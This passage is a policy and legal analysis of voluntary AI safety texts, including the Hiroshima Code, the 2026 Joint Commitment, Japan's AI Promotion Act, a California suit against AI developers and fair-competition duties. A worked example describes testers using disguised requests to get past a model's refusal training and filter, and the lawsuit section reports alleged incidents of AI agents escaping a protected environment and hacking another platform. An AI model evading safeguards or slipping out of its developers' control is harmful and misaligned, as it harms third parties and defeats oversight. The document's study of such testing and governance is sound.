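### The Code beside other voluntary texts

Each of the eight commitments in the White House text of July 2023 has a counterpart in the Hiroshima Code. The G7 extended some of these commitments and added three actions, on governance policies, technical standards and data protection. For example, the American companies promised to encourage outsiders to report flaws, while Action II also covers monitoring by the developer. The companies promised research on societal risks, and Action VIII adds research on safety and security risks. Five of the seven risks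 listed in the Code also have close counterparts in the American text. The G7 added the other two, which are chain reactions and threats to democratic values and human rights.

The table compares the Code with four other voluntary texts on the points that matter most for reducing risk.

| Text | Testing | Risk thresholds | Outside checks | Incident sharing | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Internal and external red-teaming | None | External red-teaming; incentives for outsiders to report flaws | Companies and governments share information on risks and attempts to get around safeguards | Protect unreleased weights against intruders and insiders |
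| Canadian code, September 2023 | Varied tests, including red-teaming, before release | None | Third-party audits before release of systems for public use | Developers keep a database of reported incidents | Assess cyber risks, including corrupted training data, and respond in proportion |
| Hiroshima Code, October 2023 | Internal and external tests at several points | None | Independent external testing | Developers share information with one another, governments, civil society and academia | Protect weights, algorithms, servers and datasets, including against insiders |
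| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Risk assessment before release and, as appropriate, before and during training | Each company defines intolerable risk | Outside evaluation as appropriate; companies explain the role of outsiders | Companies work towards sharing information | Protect unreleased weights against intruders and insiders |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Includes testing by outsiders | No common limits | Outside testing "where appropriate" | Shared alerts about serious incidents | A general aim, named in the title |

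The Seoul commitments differ most from the others on thresholds. Each company promises to define the level at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how it will keep risks below that level. If it cannot do so, it promises not to develop or release the model at all.

The G7 has no such procedure. The preamble to the Code says that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but developers never have to define a substantial risk in advance. A developer can therefore run its tests, see the results and only then decide that the remaining risk is reasonable.

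A threshold written before testing makes a bad result harder to dismiss, and outsiders can compare the result with the threshold if the company publishes both. But the threshold's value depends on the company, because each signatory writes its own and can set it high or change it later. Two companies could test equally dangerous models and reach opposite conclusions while both keeping the promises they made in Seoul.

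Canada's code is the most demanding of the five on outside checks. A test shows what a model can do, while an audit can also show whether the developer followed its own procedures and reported the results honestly. But the Canadian government asks for audits only when a system is open to the public, and the code has no rules on who may do them. The Joint Commitment of September 2026 also includes outside audits.

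The Paris Call came three years after the Hiroshima Code but is no stricter on testing. Stanciuc reported that its signatories accept outside tests "where appropriate" and set no common risk limits. The Call's promise of shared alerts is narrower than Action IV but more definite, because a serious incident should trigger an alert. Action IV asks developers to work "towards" responsible sharing and sets no particular time when they must tell anyone.

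### Example: a model that finds software flaws

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that finds flaws in software better than most human experts do. Software companies could use it to repair their products, but criminals could use it to break into them. In the Code, the G7 lists offensive cyber capabilities as a risk but adds that they can have defensive uses and "might be appropriate to include in a system".

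Under Action I, the developer tests the model before release, inside a closed network so that it cannot attack real systems. Its own staff and an independent security firm give the model 100 programs, each with a serious flaw known to the testers. The model finds 70 of the flaws and writes working attack code for 30 of them. The developer then trains it to refuse suspicious requests and adds a filter that blocks attack code. In a second round, the testers disguise their requests and obtain working attack code for 4 programs. The developer records the results of both rounds.

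The testers should also check the other six risks, since a cyber capability can lead to several of them. They could give the model the tools that customers will give it and see whether it can take control of a simulated power station. They could check whether it can break into another computer and copy itself there. They should also consider a chain reaction, because thousands of companies may use the same software and a single flaw in it would expose them all.

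Action II begins at release. The developer monitors requests for signs of attacks, closes the accounts of abusers and pays people who report new ways around the filter. It can do this only while customers use the model on computers it controls. If it publishes the weights, anyone can remove the safeguards, and the developer can neither see the misuse nor withdraw the model. The Code does not rule out publishing the weights, as Action VI addresses "unsanctioned release" and unauthorized access.

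The transparency report under Action III describes the tests, including the 4 successful attacks in the second round. The G7 asks for "meaningful information" and lets the developer decide how much to reveal. Customers and researchers need enough detail to judge the danger, but publishing the exact disguised requests would teach criminals how to get past the filter. A sensible solution would be to publish the numbers and the general method, and to give the exact requests only to people who need them.

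Under Action IV, the developer tells other AI companies and the relevant authorities about the disguised requests, since the same trick may work on other models. The right course is less clear if the model has also found unknown flaws in widely used commercial software. The G7 wrote the Code mainly for the risks and weaknesses of AI systems, and no action deals expressly with flaws that an AI system finds in other people's products. Responsible practice in computer security is to tell the maker privately and allow time for a repair. The developer could do this in the spirit of Action IV, but the text sets no deadline or order for informing people.

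Under Action V, the developer should already have a published policy on how it assesses and handles such risks. A good policy would name the person who can stop the release and protect that person from commercial pressure, but the G7 asks for neither. Action VI matters more for this model than for most, because a thief who took the weights could remove the safeguards, and the model could then write attack code for 30 programs, as it did in the first test. The developer therefore limits how many employees can access the weights and watches for unusual copying.

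Action VII adds little because a watermark is harder to hide in computer code than in ordinary prose. There are fewer ways to write code that works, and criminals can rewrite the code to remove the watermark. The developer can reasonably say that reliably watermarking code is not technically feasible, but it could still label the service clearly as AI.

For Action VIII, the developer might fund research on automatic repair, so that software makers can fix flaws as quickly as the model finds them. Any amount of funding would satisfy the Code. Free access to the model for hospitals and for volunteers who maintain public software would fit Action IX, at least loosely, since global health is one of its examples. Under Action X, the developer could offer its 100-program test as the basis for an international standard, which would let buyers compare models from different companies.

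Much of the work under Action XI, the last in the Code, belongs at the start of development. Public computer code sometimes contains passwords that programmers left there by mistake, and a model trained on it may repeat them. The developer should remove such secrets from the training data where it can and test whether the finished model reveals any. It should also consider the copyright in the code it used.

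The developer still has to decide whether to release the model. It could offer the model to everyone at once, give software makers three months' head start, or keep it for internal use. The Code would allow any of these choices as long as the developer considers the remaining risk reasonable. If the developer had signed the Seoul commitments, it would also have to compare the 4 successful attacks with a limit it had set itself. It could go ahead if that limit were 10, but would have to improve the safeguards or hold the model back if it were 2.

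## In what sense a voluntary duty is an obligation

Ignoring all eleven actions of the Hiroshima Code would not in itself break any law. But if a developer had told the public that it followed the Code, a regulator could accuse it of deception, and if it had promised in a contract to follow the Code, the customer could sue. The force of a voluntary duty therefore depends partly on its text and partly on other law.

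### Three scales for how law-like a rule is

Abbott, Keohane, Moravcsik and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, proposed three scales for describing international agreements:

- Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds the parties. At the top is an unconditional legal duty, and at the bottom is a text whose drafters expressly deny any intention to create one.
- Precision is how clearly a rule defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. "Drive carefully" is imprecise, while "do not exceed 50 kilometres an hour" is precise.
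- Delegation is the authority that the parties give a third party to interpret the rule, apply it, settle disputes or make further rules. It is highest when a court can issue binding decisions and lowest when the parties simply bargain with each other.

A rule can be high on one scale and low on another. The arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union were binding and precise, but no court could rule on a breach. Abbott and colleagues reserve the term "hard law" for rules that are high on all three scales, and they list the G7 itself among arrangements that are low on all three. They wrote about agreements between states, so the scales need some adapting for texts addressed to companies.

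The Hiroshima Code is at the bottom of the obligation scale, since the G7 calls it voluntary guidance and no developer has to sign it. A company that completes the OECD's Reporting Framework is slightly higher on that scale, because it makes public statements about its conduct that could prove false. The Code is uneven in its precision, naming particular risks to test for but leaving "unreasonable risks" undefined. It involves almost no delegation, because the OECD collects and publishes companies' answers but cannot rule that a company has broken the Code.

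Japan's Guidelines are also low on obligation, especially since the ministries softened their wording on the Code in March 2026. The Guidelines are somewhat more precise, because the appendix contains checklists and practical examples. The checklists mostly cover what a firm should consider, not what result it should reach. The ministries revise the text but don't certify firms or decide complaints under it.

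### How a voluntary text can gain legal force

These scores describe only the texts. Other law can attach consequences to a voluntary text in at least four ways, and older cases from outside AI illustrate each.

The most direct way for a voluntary duty to become enforceable is through the law against deceiving consumers. If a company announces that it follows a code, the announcement matters to customers, and the company then does something else, a regulator can sue over the false statement even though the code was voluntary. In the United States this is mainly the job of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces competition law.

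Google went through this process twice. In 2011 the FTC accused it of several deceptions over Buzz, a social network. One charge was that Google had falsely claimed to follow the US-EU Safe Harbor, a voluntary privacy framework. Google settled without a fine and accepted an order not to misrepresent its privacy practices, including its compliance with such programmes. In 2012 it paid $22.5 million to settle charges that it had broken the order by tracking users of Apple's Safari browser. One charge concerned a voluntary advertising industry code that Google said it followed.

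Consumer law works best when a company has made a specific promise. Someone can check the claim that "independent experts test every model before release", whereas a company risks very little by saying it takes safety seriously. Much of the Hiroshima Code is vague, so a general statement of support for it would be hard to prove false. A company can also withdraw a promise before breaking it, or make none. Consumer law may therefore give cautious lawyers a reason to keep voluntary commitments vague.

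A contract can make a voluntary standard binding between two parties. If the buyer writes the standard into the agreement and the supplier signs, the buyer can claim money or end the agreement if the supplier doesn't meet the standard. In the payment card industry, for example, the card companies wrote a data security standard, and shops and restaurants accept it in the contracts that let them take cards.

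In 2014 thieves stole about 60,000 card numbers from the American restaurant chain P.F. Chang's. Under its rules, Mastercard charged the chain's payment processor about $1.9 million, and the processor passed the charge on to the chain under their contract. P.F. Chang's paid and then sued its insurer. A federal court ruled for the insurer in 2016, partly because the policy excluded liabilities that the chain had taken on by contract.

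A government could use procurement in the same way and buy advanced AI only from developers that report on how they follow the Hiroshima Code. That would affect only developers that want to sell to the government. Usually only the government could enforce this contract term, so a member of the public harmed by the system would need some other ground to sue.

In a negligence case, an injured person has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. A voluntary standard can help show what a careful organisation would have done. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a college football player lost part of a leg after a hospital treated a fracture badly. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the jury could consider the hospital's own bylaws and the standards of a private accreditation body. These did not settle whether the hospital had been negligent, but they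 helped the jury judge what was feasible and what the hospital should have known.

Following an industry's usual practice does not guarantee winning in court, either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that the crews would have heard about on a working radio. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still found the tugs unseaworthy, reasoning that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

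A court could use the Hiroshima Code in a similar way. Suppose a developer skips outside testing and its model then helps a criminal shut down a hospital. The victims could cite Action I as evidence that developers knew of the risk and considered independent tests feasible. They would still have to show that such a test would probably have found the flaw, which could be difficult. Some firms may hesitate to sign detailed pledges that plaintiffs could later quote against them, although evidence about industry standards can also count against firms that never signed anything.

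Finally, a legislature can refer to a voluntary text in a statute. Texas did this in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026. A company accused of breaking that law has a defence if it found the violation through an internal review and substantially follows a recognised framework, such as the generative AI profile of the risk management framework from NIST, the American standards agency. NIST's framework is still voluntary, but a company in Texas now has a legal reason to follow it. The EU's Code of Practice has an even closer link to a statute, the AI Act.

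### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities is the clearest recent attempt to create an obligation without law. President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed it on September 29, 2026, after a meeting at the White House, and Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page, deliberately light-touch pact. The press also called it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

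The signatories start from the principle that each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes much of the text, companies that train and deploy frontier models are then to set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company must also ensure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
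2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which mainly makes chips. They also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards as models improve.

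The accord creates a somewhat stronger obligation than the Hiroshima Code. Named executives signed it and wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" whether or not a law requires it. But they undertook no legal duty. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, noted that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Duball reported that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. The accord is probably not a contract either, since the companies received nothing definite in return. Calling it "morally binding" can only mean that a company that broke its word would do wrong and might lose the trust of the public or the president.

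The accord is fairly precise about structure. Outsiders could check whether a company has a board committee and an outside auditor, which they can't do with a promise to prioritize research. But the signatories set no deadline, do not say how often audits should take place, and do not define an independent auditor or promise to publish the results. The audit standard is also weak, because the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended" and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a company designs a filter to stop half of all dangerous requests and the filter does so, the company could pass the audit even though its model is dangerous.

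Third parties get some authority, but the company would presumably hire the auditor itself, and the reports go to its own board. Rugaber and colleagues reported that Trump said about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would name someone to oversee the agreement. Five days later he appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Its members include Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026).

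The task force looks more like a policy group than a supervisor. It adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. So it should finish in mid-February 2027. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on AI risk in three areas, including model control and accountability. That work could lead to firmer rules, but it is different from checking whether six companies have kept their word.

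Officials expect legal pressure to come from securities law. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Scott Kupor, a co-chair of the task force, and others believe the consequences of outside audits and reports to boards under that law rival ordinary government oversight. This reasoning is plausible up to a point. Once an auditor has told a board that a model's safeguards don't work, investors and regulators can sue the company if it materially misleads investors by saying that they do. But securities law protects investors, and a company can satisfy it by disclosing a danger and carrying on. Basu notes that Anthropic's leaked prospectus already warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

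Consumer law could apply as well. Duball points out that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse. But on October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report summarised by Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a page on an unsigned news site. If a signatory advertised an independent audit that never took place, the FTC could bring the kind of case it brought against Google.

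A duty can also be legally voluntary but hard to refuse in practice. The Commerce Department runs a voluntary review of new models, and Curi reported that the top models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had gone through it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the government had asked for this. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, puts "voluntarily" in quotation marks when describing this decision and argues that OpenAI had noticed how the government treated Anthropic. None of the three scales captures this kind of pressure. It can make a company act quickly, but it depends on what officials want at the time, and a company cannot look up its duties in advance or easily appeal them.

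### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament took almost the opposite course when it enacted a duty for companies in the AI Promotion Act of May 2025 but attached no penalty to it. The Act mostly concerns the government itself. It created an AI Strategy Headquarters, led by the prime minister, and requires a national plan for AI.

Article 7 covers businesses that develop or provide AI-based products and services, or that use AI in their work. They must try to use AI to become more efficient and to create new industries. They must also cooperate with the measures that national and local governments take under the Act. Cooperation is worded as a legal duty, but the Act contains no fines. It also has no higher tier of duties for developers of advanced AI, so the developer of one of the world's most advanced models has the same duty to cooperate as a small software firm.

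Article 16 sets out the government's powers. The government is to gather information about AI, analyse cases in which improper development or use has violated people's rights, and consider countermeasures. It can then give guidance and advice to the businesses concerned.

Suppose a company's chatbot reveals patients' medical records. Officials could study the case and ask the company what went wrong, and the company should cooperate. Officials could then advise it to change its safeguards. If it refused, they could take no stronger measure under the Act and would have to use another law, such as the one on personal information, which lets a regulator issue binding orders. Japan's Administrative Procedure Act also treats compliance with official guidance as voluntary and forbids officials to punish a firm for declining it. Many Japanese firms follow such guidance anyway because they deal with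 the same ministries year after year.

Article 13 of the Act requires Japan's government to prepare basic guidelines that reflect the intent of international norms. On December 19, 2025, the AI Strategy Headquarters adopted the resulting guideline on the proper development and use of AI. The Hiroshima documents are the obvious candidates for the "international norms", so the Act gives them an indirect place in Japanese law. But unlike the Texas legislature, Japan's parliament did not attach a defence or any other legal benefit to following them.

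The Act shows that a text can be law and still be hard to enforce. The table compares it with the three voluntary texts.

| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Code | Very low: voluntary guidance with no signatories | Low to medium: named risks, but key terms undefined | Very low: the OECD publishes companies' reports |
| Japan's Guidelines | Very low: "non-binding soft law" | Medium: checklists and examples | Very low: ministries revise the text |
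| Joint Commitment | Low: signed promises without legal force | Medium on structure, low on results | Low: auditors and board committees inside each company's own system |
| AI Promotion Act | Medium: a statutory duty without a penalty | Low: a general duty to cooperate | Low: the government can investigate and advise |

### The California suit of November 2026

Four nonprofit groups have asked a court to impose obligations that neither Congress nor the companies have accepted. Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12, 2026. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models.

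The groups rely on section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, known as the Unfair Competition Law. It forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, whether or not they harm rivals. A plaintiff can usually base a claim of an unlawful practice on a breach of another law.

In 2002 the state's highest court let an activist sue Nike under this law and a related one over its public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike settled the next year, before any court had decided whether the statements were misleading. The California law therefore offers one way to challenge what a company says about its own voluntary standards.

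The new suit is mainly about conduct, not broken promises. According to Bot Mutiny, the groups call five practices unlawful. Two are letting AI systems improve themselves recursively and building AI that matches human intelligence or far exceeds it (superintelligence). The other three are releasing systems that could cause a catastrophe, break into other people's computers or slip out of their developers' control. The groups also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as public health.

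Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins its argument with recent incidents. It alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a protected environment in July 2026 and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. It also lists other cases, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

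The groups then quote the companies' own warnings. Amodei put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent, and Anthropic told investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The groups conclude that the companies know they cannot reliably control their systems and that a court should therefore stop them.

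The claim about hacking seems the strongest, because California already has a law against unauthorized access to computers and the plaintiffs can cite actual incidents. Two of the legal teams behind the suit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Gerstein Harrow, had already used that law in a class action against OpenAI over the July incident. The claim about superintelligence is harder, since no statute yet forbids developing it. The executives' warnings may show that the companies foresaw serious harm, but foreseeing harm is not itself unlawful.

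The nonprofits must also show that they are entitled to sue. Since a 2004 ballot measure, private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. California's Supreme Court eased the rule for organisations in 2023, in a case between a doctors' association and the insurer Aetna. An organisation can now qualify if it spent resources responding to a practice that threatened its mission, as long as the spending was separate from the lawsuit. If the groups win, they can get a court order but not damages. The judge could also order something much narrower than a freeze, such as a ban on testing agents with access to the open internet.

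Either side could use the Joint Commitment. The companies could cite their audits as evidence of care. The plaintiffs could answer that six of the industry's leaders had promised to ensure that their models do not hack other systems, and so evidently thought this necessary and possible.

By November 13 none of the companies had filed a response and no court had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny. In a separate case, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 and in September asked a judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in November, but an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training of its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards in place.

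## What "fair competition" asks, and whether extra duties favour large firms

Fair competition is the ninth of the ten common principles in Japan's Guidelines, and it consists of one sentence. In version 1.2, the two ministries expect every firm to "maintain the fair competitive environment surrounding AI". The purpose is to let new businesses and services appear, keep the economy growing and help solve social problems. The ministries do not explain how a firm should maintain this environment or what would damage it.

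Fair competition is the only one of the ten principles without numbered points. Its row in the ministries' table of extra matters for developers, providers and business users contains only dashes. The ministries add that a dash does not excuse a firm from acting, because the common text still applies. The developer of one of the world's most advanced models therefore has the same duty under this principle as a shop that uses a chatbot.

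In version 1.1, the ministries also labelled each of the twelve Hiroshima principles with one or more of the ten common principles, but never with fair competition. They labelled safety research only with innovation, and information sharing among developers, which can raise questions under competition law, with security, transparency, accountability and innovation. Human-centricity, the first of the common principles, was never used as a label either, which weakens the omission as evidence that the ministries neglected fair competition. They removed all the labels in version 1.2.

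The ministries' *AI Guidelines for Business Appendix* (2025), the companion to version 1.1, mentions the concern that data and profits could become concentrated among a few AI developers, but offers no remedy. It explains how developers and providers can apply many of the common principles, but has no entry for fair competition. In a marked-up copy of the 2026 appendix from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, a table links the same risk to human-centricity and fair competition, but the columns for what developers, providers and business users should do are empty, as they are for unemployment. The ministries note in their outline that some of the listed risks need a response from society as a whole, including government, and these probably include concentration and unemployment.

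### Three meanings of fair competition

"Fair competition" can mean at least three things, and a firm can satisfy one while failing another. It can mean that firms do not form cartels or abuse market power. It can mean that new firms can enter the market, get access to chips, data and customers, and offer products that work with those of other firms. Or it can mean that rivals carry equal safety burdens, so that no firm gains by being careless.

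Suppose a developer sells access to its model through an API. Two hundred companies build products on it, including a start-up whose coding assistant competes with the developer's own. The developer cuts off the start-up, saying its traffic poses a security risk.

In August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models. Anthropic said that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products, but that OpenAI could still have access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. The case shows that a developer can separate access for safety work from access for commercial use. It is weak evidence of how a start-up would fare, because it involved two large rivals and a contract.

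In the hypothetical case, the first question under competition law would be how much market power the developer has. A firm can usually choose its customers. Japan's Fair Trade Commission (JFTC), which enforces the country's Anti-Monopoly Act, prioritises exclusion cases involving firms with more than about half of a market. If the start-up can switch to one of several comparable models, the developer has probably done nothing unlawful, even if its security reason is false. If the developer is dominant, the reason matters, and an authority would ask for evidence of the threat and consider whether a milder measure, such as a limit on the number of requests, would have been enough. It would also compare the start-up with other customers, because security would be a poor explanation if a bank sent the same kind of traffic and kept its access.

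A lawful cut-off can still make the market harder to enter. The other 199 companies have learned that they may lose access to the model if they become successful competitors, so they may invest less in their products. The developer could reduce this damage by publishing its security criteria in advance, giving notice and letting customers appeal. None of these steps would require the developer to keep serving someone who is attacking its systems.

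Fair competition could also mean that developers carry equal safety burdens. If a developer checks its customers' identities and monitors their requests for misuse, as Action II of the Hiroshima Code suggests, it is at a disadvantage against a rival that does neither and charges less. But "equal" could mean that both follow the same rules, spend the same share of their budgets, or take the same care for the same danger. A small firm with a dangerous model would have light duties if they were based on its budget, but heavy duties if they were based on risk.

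| Meaning of fair competition | Question about the closed interface | Who can put it right |
|---|---|---|
| No cartels or abuse of power | Does a dominant developer use security as a pretext? | Competition authority or court |
| A market open to new firms | Can the start-up find another model or regain access? | The developer, its rivals and government |
| Equal safety burdens | Do rivals take similar care with similar customers? | Whoever sets the duties |

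The ministries' sentence best fits the idea of an open market, because its stated purpose is to create new businesses and services. Yet the most practical advice on that subject appears under the tenth principle, innovation, rather than under the principle on competition. The ministries tell firms to make their systems work with others, to follow standard specifications where these exist and to help maintain an environment that produces the data AI needs. A developer that closed its interface to competitors would find this harder to reconcile with the innovation principle than with the competition principle.

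### The objection that one firm cannot maintain a market

The ministries kept the fair competition principle after CCIA (2024), a trade association of technology and communications firms, objected to it in the consultation on their first draft. CCIA accepted that protecting competition is an important policy goal, but argued that the Anti-Monopoly Act and the JFTC already cover the subject, so another guideline could create overlap that confuses firms and regulators. It also found it unclear how an individual company should act on a market-wide goal when developing and deploying AI.

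The association represents Google, Meta and other firms that competition authorities often target, so it has an interest in fewer competition rules. Its point about individual firms is still a good one, because a developer can test its own model but cannot decide how many rivals it has. On a literal reading, a successful company might best maintain a competitive market by no longer winning customers, which nobody intends.

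The argument about overlap with competition law is weaker. That law does not forbid everything that makes a market hard to enter, as the closed interface shows, and voluntary guidance can cover conduct that is lawful but harmful. CCIA itself called Japan's voluntary approach productive. Citing the JFTC's advice in the guidance would also make it less likely that two ministries and a regulator give firms different answers.

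The best reply to CCIA is that a goal for the whole market can usually be turned into tasks for one firm. India's competition authority took this approach in March 2026, when it advised companies to audit their own AI tools for anti-competitive effects, according to New Kerala's *CCI Urges AI Self-Audits to Prevent Anti-Competitive Practices* (2026). A retailer could, for instance, check whether its pricing software uses confidential data from rivals. It can make that check, and show afterwards that it did, without having to maintain competition in the whole retail trade.

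This reply shows that the ministries could have written a useful principle on competition, but the sentence they published contains no task of this kind. CCIA is therefore right about the wording, even if competition belongs in the Guidelines.

### What competition authorities expect of firms

Competition authorities have been far more specific than the ministries. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) proposed principles for foundation models in September 2023 and revised them in April 2024, in an update to its *AI Foundation Models* report. It had found more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same few companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. It worried mainly that firms would withhold essential inputs and use their existing products to steer customers' choices, and that partnerships would make both problems worse.

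Like the Japanese sentence, the CMA's principles describe healthy markets, but each is specific enough to suggest something a company could do. The examples in the right-hand column do not come from the CMA.

| CMA principle | Meaning | Example of a task for one firm |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Developers can obtain chips, data and other key inputs | A cloud company sells computing time to rivals of its own AI unit |
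| Diversity | Different models and business models survive, both open and closed | A large customer tests open-weight models before it signs an exclusive contract |
| Choice | Customers can choose among models and switch | A provider lets customers export their data and settings |
| Fair dealing | Firms do not favour their own products or force customers to buy them together | An office software company sells its AI assistant separately |
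| Transparency | Customers know the risks and limits of a model | A developer publishes its test results |
| Accountability | Developers and deployers take responsibility for outputs | A contract states who answers for which failures |

Transparency and accountability appear here as conditions for competition, while in Japan's Guidelines and the Hiroshima Code they are mainly ways to reduce risk. A transparency report under Action III can serve both purposes, since buyers who can compare two models' safety have a reason to prefer the safer one. The report may help small developers most, because buyers who know nothing about a model's quality tend to choose a well-known developer.

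The JFTC opened its own inquiry in October 2024 with a discussion paper, *Generative AI and Competition*. The JFTC asked about firms that restrict rivals' access to inputs, favour their own services or tie an AI product to one that customers already need. It also asked whether AI could help competitors move their prices together, and whether large firms use partnerships to acquire a smaller firm's staff. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research centre that commented on the paper in November 2024, said the issues mainly concerned semiconductors, data and skilled people. These issues are much more concrete than a "fair competitive environment". The JFTC labelled its June 2025 follow-up report version 1.0 and continued to gather information.

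In July 2024, the UK, EU and American authorities issued a joint statement on competition in generative AI. They named three principles that would generally help competition: fair dealing, interoperability and choice. They promised to examine closely any claim that interoperability, meaning that products from different companies work together, requires sacrificing privacy or security. Such a claim could still be true, but the developer in the example would have to support it with evidence.

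The statement created no new law, and each authority kept its own powers. Competition authorities from the whole G7, including Japan's, endorsed similar ideas at a meeting in Rome that October. The G7 therefore has separate texts on safe AI development and on competition in the AI industry. The Hiroshima Code does not refer to the later competition principles, so developers have to reconcile the two themselves.

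Japan has since adopted an act on smartphone software, which took full effect in December 2025 and requires Apple and Google to open parts of their systems to rivals. They may refuse in order to protect security, privacy or children, but only if no less restrictive measure would achieve that aim. The act does not cover AI models in general, but its test is also sensible for a developer that closes an interface. The ministries could add it to the Guidelines in two sentences.

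Authorities have also begun to act on how AI products are distributed. Late in 2025, the European Commission and Italy's competition authority took action against Meta over terms that kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp's service for businesses. Meta said the chatbots strained systems it had not designed for them. The Italian authority nevertheless ordered Meta to suspend the terms while the investigation continued. Technical necessity is similar to security as an excuse for excluding rivals.

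American policy has become more cautious. In January 2025, FTC staff reported that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could limit rivals' access to computing power and skilled people. That July, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review investigations begun under the previous administration to make sure they did not unduly burden AI innovation. The heads of both American agencies that signed the 2024 statement had left office by then.

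Ravneet Kaur, who chairs India's competition authority, listed concentration in the AI supply chain among the risks, but she said that AI also helps small firms reach markets and lowers the cost of competing, according to Asianet Newsable's *CCI issues guidance for self-auditing AI to curb anti-competitive risks*. A few companies may control the leading models while thousands of small firms use them to compete in law, design or retail. Duties that apply only to model developers directly affect the market for models, and they affect the markets those small firms serve mainly through the price of using the models.

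### The charge that safety duties protect large firms

Critics of AI regulation often argue that safety duties entrench incumbents, the firms that already lead a market. The argument runs as follows:

1. Much of the cost of a safety duty is fixed, so it does not grow with the size of the firm.
2. Fixed costs weigh more heavily on small firms.
3. Large firms help to write the duties and choose ones that they can easily meet.
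4. The duties therefore keep new competitors out.

The conclusion also assumes that small firms have to carry out the duties and that the cost is large compared with a new developer's other expenses. Critics often leave both assumptions unstated.

#### Fixed costs

The premise about fixed costs is partly true. A developer needs people who can design dangerous-capability tests whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Security also has a high fixed cost, since thieves may want a small firm's model weights as much as a large firm's if the models are equally capable. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research institute RAND, describes five levels of protection, ranging from defence against amateurs to defence against the most capable states. The higher levels require specialised staff, equipment and facilities that a start-up could not easily buy in small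 quantities.

Other costs grow with the business. A firm with more users has more requests to monitor and more reports of misuse to investigate, and a firm that releases ten models a year has more testing to do than a firm that releases one. A simple formula combines the two kinds of cost:

compliance cost as a share of budget = variable rate + fixed cost ÷ budget

Suppose a safety programme costs $2 million plus 1 percent of the development budget.

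| Development budget | Cost of the programme | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $2.5 million | 5% |
| $500 million | $7 million | 1.4% |
| $10 billion | $102 million | 1.02% |

The small developer's share is about five times the largest developer's, but most of the difference disappears once a budget reaches $500 million. The claim that extra duties favour large firms is therefore strongest for developers well below the size of the leading laboratories.

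#### The weight on small firms

Few studies have measured what extra duties cost developers of advanced AI, and much of the available evidence comes from neighbouring fields. A 2021 study for the European Commission by Renda and colleagues estimated that a company starting from nothing would pay between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up a quality management system for a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants. Upkeep would cost about €71,000 a year. The set-up cost would take 19 to 33 percent of a start-up's budget of €1 million, but less than 1 percent of a budget of €50 million. These figures are forecasts and cover different duties from those in the Hiroshima Code, but they suggest that the same burden can be severe for a small application company and minor for a company that trains large models.

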